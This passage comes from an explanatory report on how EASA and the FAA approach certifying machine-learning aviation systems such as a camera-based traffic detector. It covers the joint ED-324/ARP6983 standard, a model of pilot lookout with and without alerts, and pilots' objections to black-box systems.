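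The limits on criticality matter more for the camera products. A traffic detector at level C stays within EASA's initial limit, which excludes trained components at levels A and B. Landing guidance may fall outside that limit, because EASA's example assumed that it could contribute to hazardous failure conditions.

### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

The FAA has not written an equivalent set of objectives. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out seven principles, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise. The agency wants to keep existing methods where they are adequate, begin with low-criticality functions, and gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It will first approve models that do not learn in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with the system's designers.

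In practice, each applicant negotiates with the FAA over what evidence it must provide, through an issue paper, as Collins did for its cruise-altitude network. The agreed method applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. The agreement settles how Collins can show compliance but does not certify the product. Other companies can learn from it but still have to reach their own agreements.

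The FAA has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements for the finished network. For a traffic detector, they would lead to questions such as these:

| Characteristic | Question for a traffic detector |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do the reported positions match the labels? |
| Behaviour | What does the network report inside its ODD, and outside it? |
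| Expected error | What share of aircraft will it miss in new encounters? |
| Level of confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence that an output is good? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output change if the picture becomes slightly brighter? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every distance, background and type of light in the ODD? |

This list would catch a weakness that a review of the development process could miss, such as a detector whose output changes sharply with brightness. But the FAA uses "unintended behaviour" narrowly. Bezzecchi and colleagues define it as the output for inputs outside the ODD. A traffic cone on an airfield in clear daylight could be inside the ODD, so mistaking it for a helicopter would count as an error, not as unintended behaviour. Engineers who looked for unintended behaviour only outside the ODD would miss this error.

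Manufacturers want one standard that both agencies accept, as they have with DO-178C. A joint committee of standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing it under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. The committee groups the network with the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs, and calls this unit a machine learning constituent. Existing standards would still govern the code and the hardware. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) presents work on tracing the draft to EASA's concept paper, with an EASA specialist among the speakers.

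Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the committee to publish a first version in mid-2026. They expected it to cover only levels C and D, because the committee's members had not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its new regulations. In July 2026, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, still described both agencies' guidance as under development. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work does not mention the standard.

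The two agencies are trying to reduce the differences. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they agreed in June to align how they approve new technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck equipment. Their leaders will review progress regularly. Daedalean's joint audits were a more direct test because, according to Alarie, both agencies examined the same evidence in the same room. If only one agency accepts that evidence, the disagreement will at least concern a real product.

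### The pilot as a safeguard

An advisory role lowers the assurance level because it makes the worst failure less serious. A pilot flying in clear weather must look out for other aircraft whether or not the cockpit has a detector. If the detector fails, the pilot is in theory no worse off than without one. If it reports an aircraft that does not exist, the pilot looks, sees nothing and flies on. If the same detector were connected to an autopilot, a false detection could turn the aircraft before anyone looked.

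The argument holds best when the pilot has time and an independent source of information. A crew that receives a poor recommendation for cruising altitude can compare it with the flight plan over several minutes. When the system reports traffic, the crew has only seconds and may have no way to check the report except to look for an aircraft that is hard to see.

The estimates from Andrews's flight tests give an idea of how much the pilot contributes. Let D be the share of aircraft that the detector reports 20 seconds before a collision. With an alert, the pilot has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the aircraft with 10 seconds left. Without one, the chance is u, which was 47 per cent. The overall chance is

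P = 0.95D + (1 − D)u.

Suppose D is 95 per cent. If a pilot who trusts the detector searches half as hard when there is no alert, u falls to 1 − √0.53, or about 27 per cent. The table also includes a pilot who fails to respond to half of the real alerts after seeing so many false ones.

| Situation | Other aircraft seen with 10 seconds left |
|---|---|
| No detector | 47% |
| Detector, with a normal lookout | 93% |
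| Detector, with half the normal search effort | 92% |
| Detector, with a normal lookout but half the alerts ignored | 70% |
| Detector, with half the search effort and half the alerts ignored | 59% |

Misplaced trust in the detector hardly changes the average, because the detector reports most aircraft. Even if the pilot puts half the effort into searching, the detector needs to report only about 30 per cent of aircraft in time for the pilot to do as well as without it, which is a strong argument for fitting the system.

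It is a weaker argument for a low assurance level, because that level depends on what happens when the system fails. When the detector misses an aircraft, the chance that the pilot also fails to see it in time rises from 53 to 73 per cent, so the claim that the pilot is no worse off is false in that case. The developer would have to include in the safety assessment both the pilot's reduced lookout and the cases where haze or a pale background hides the aircraft from both camera and pilot.

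False alerts worsen the average more. If a helicopter has one real encounter every ten hours and one false alert every hour, only one alert in 11 is real. Searching for ten seconds after each false alert would take up less than 0.3 per cent of the flight, so the distraction does little harm unless the alert comes at a bad moment, such as just before landing. The harm is much greater if pilots learn to ignore the alerts.

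Daedalean has tried to measure how pilots use its system. Alarie said the company hired outside pilots, gave them basic training and had them fly increasingly difficult scenarios in a Robinson R44 cabin surrounded by a screen. The pilots then rated the system, and EASA has to make its own assessment. Such trials can show whether the display distracts pilots or helps them find traffic. They are less suited to measuring trust, which may grow over months of correct alerts. Pilots who know they are testing a traffic detector also probably look out more than usual.

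EASA accepts that a human role needs its own evidence. In its September 2026 paper, it says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For PilotEye, the answer would include data on how often pilots look outside after a year of using it.

### The pilots' objection to black boxes

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The ECA wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It also says people must keep sole authority over decisions, and warns against rules that could give a machine even limited authority.

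EASA replies in the same article that its framework limits what AI can do at first. The agency will restrict how critical the systems may be and prohibit learning in service. Developers must show that their data represent the operating conditions, and organisations must monitor performance and keep records that investigators can use. Users must also receive enough explanation to know the system's limits and step in.

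The two sides disagree more about the authority of future systems than about PilotEye's. An advisory display leaves the decision with the pilot, as the ECA wants, but EASA's proposal also covers Level 2, where a system can act automatically under human oversight. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in the article that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

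EASA's reply on understanding is less complete. Its measures let people examine the data, the test results and the output, but nobody can follow the processing from pixels to detection as an engineer follows code. No deep image network can meet the ECA's condition if it means that people must understand each step. If it means that they must be able to investigate and correct a failure, a developer could keep the image, reproduce the output with the frozen network and retrain it. The traffic cone shows that such an investigation can succeed, though a convincing explanation of one failure does not rule out further failures.

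In-service monitoring can make up for some of this, but it is much better at finding false alerts, which leave a record, than missed aircraft, which may leave none if the pilot didn't notice them either. Daedalean's system already receives radio reports from other aircraft, so an operator could use ordinary flights to keep counting how often the camera missed an aircraft that the radio had reported. This count would not cover gliders and balloons without radio equipment, which the camera is most needed to find. The ECA also wants pilots to give collective consent before anyone uses the data they generate, so operators would need an agreement with pilots before collecting these recordings.
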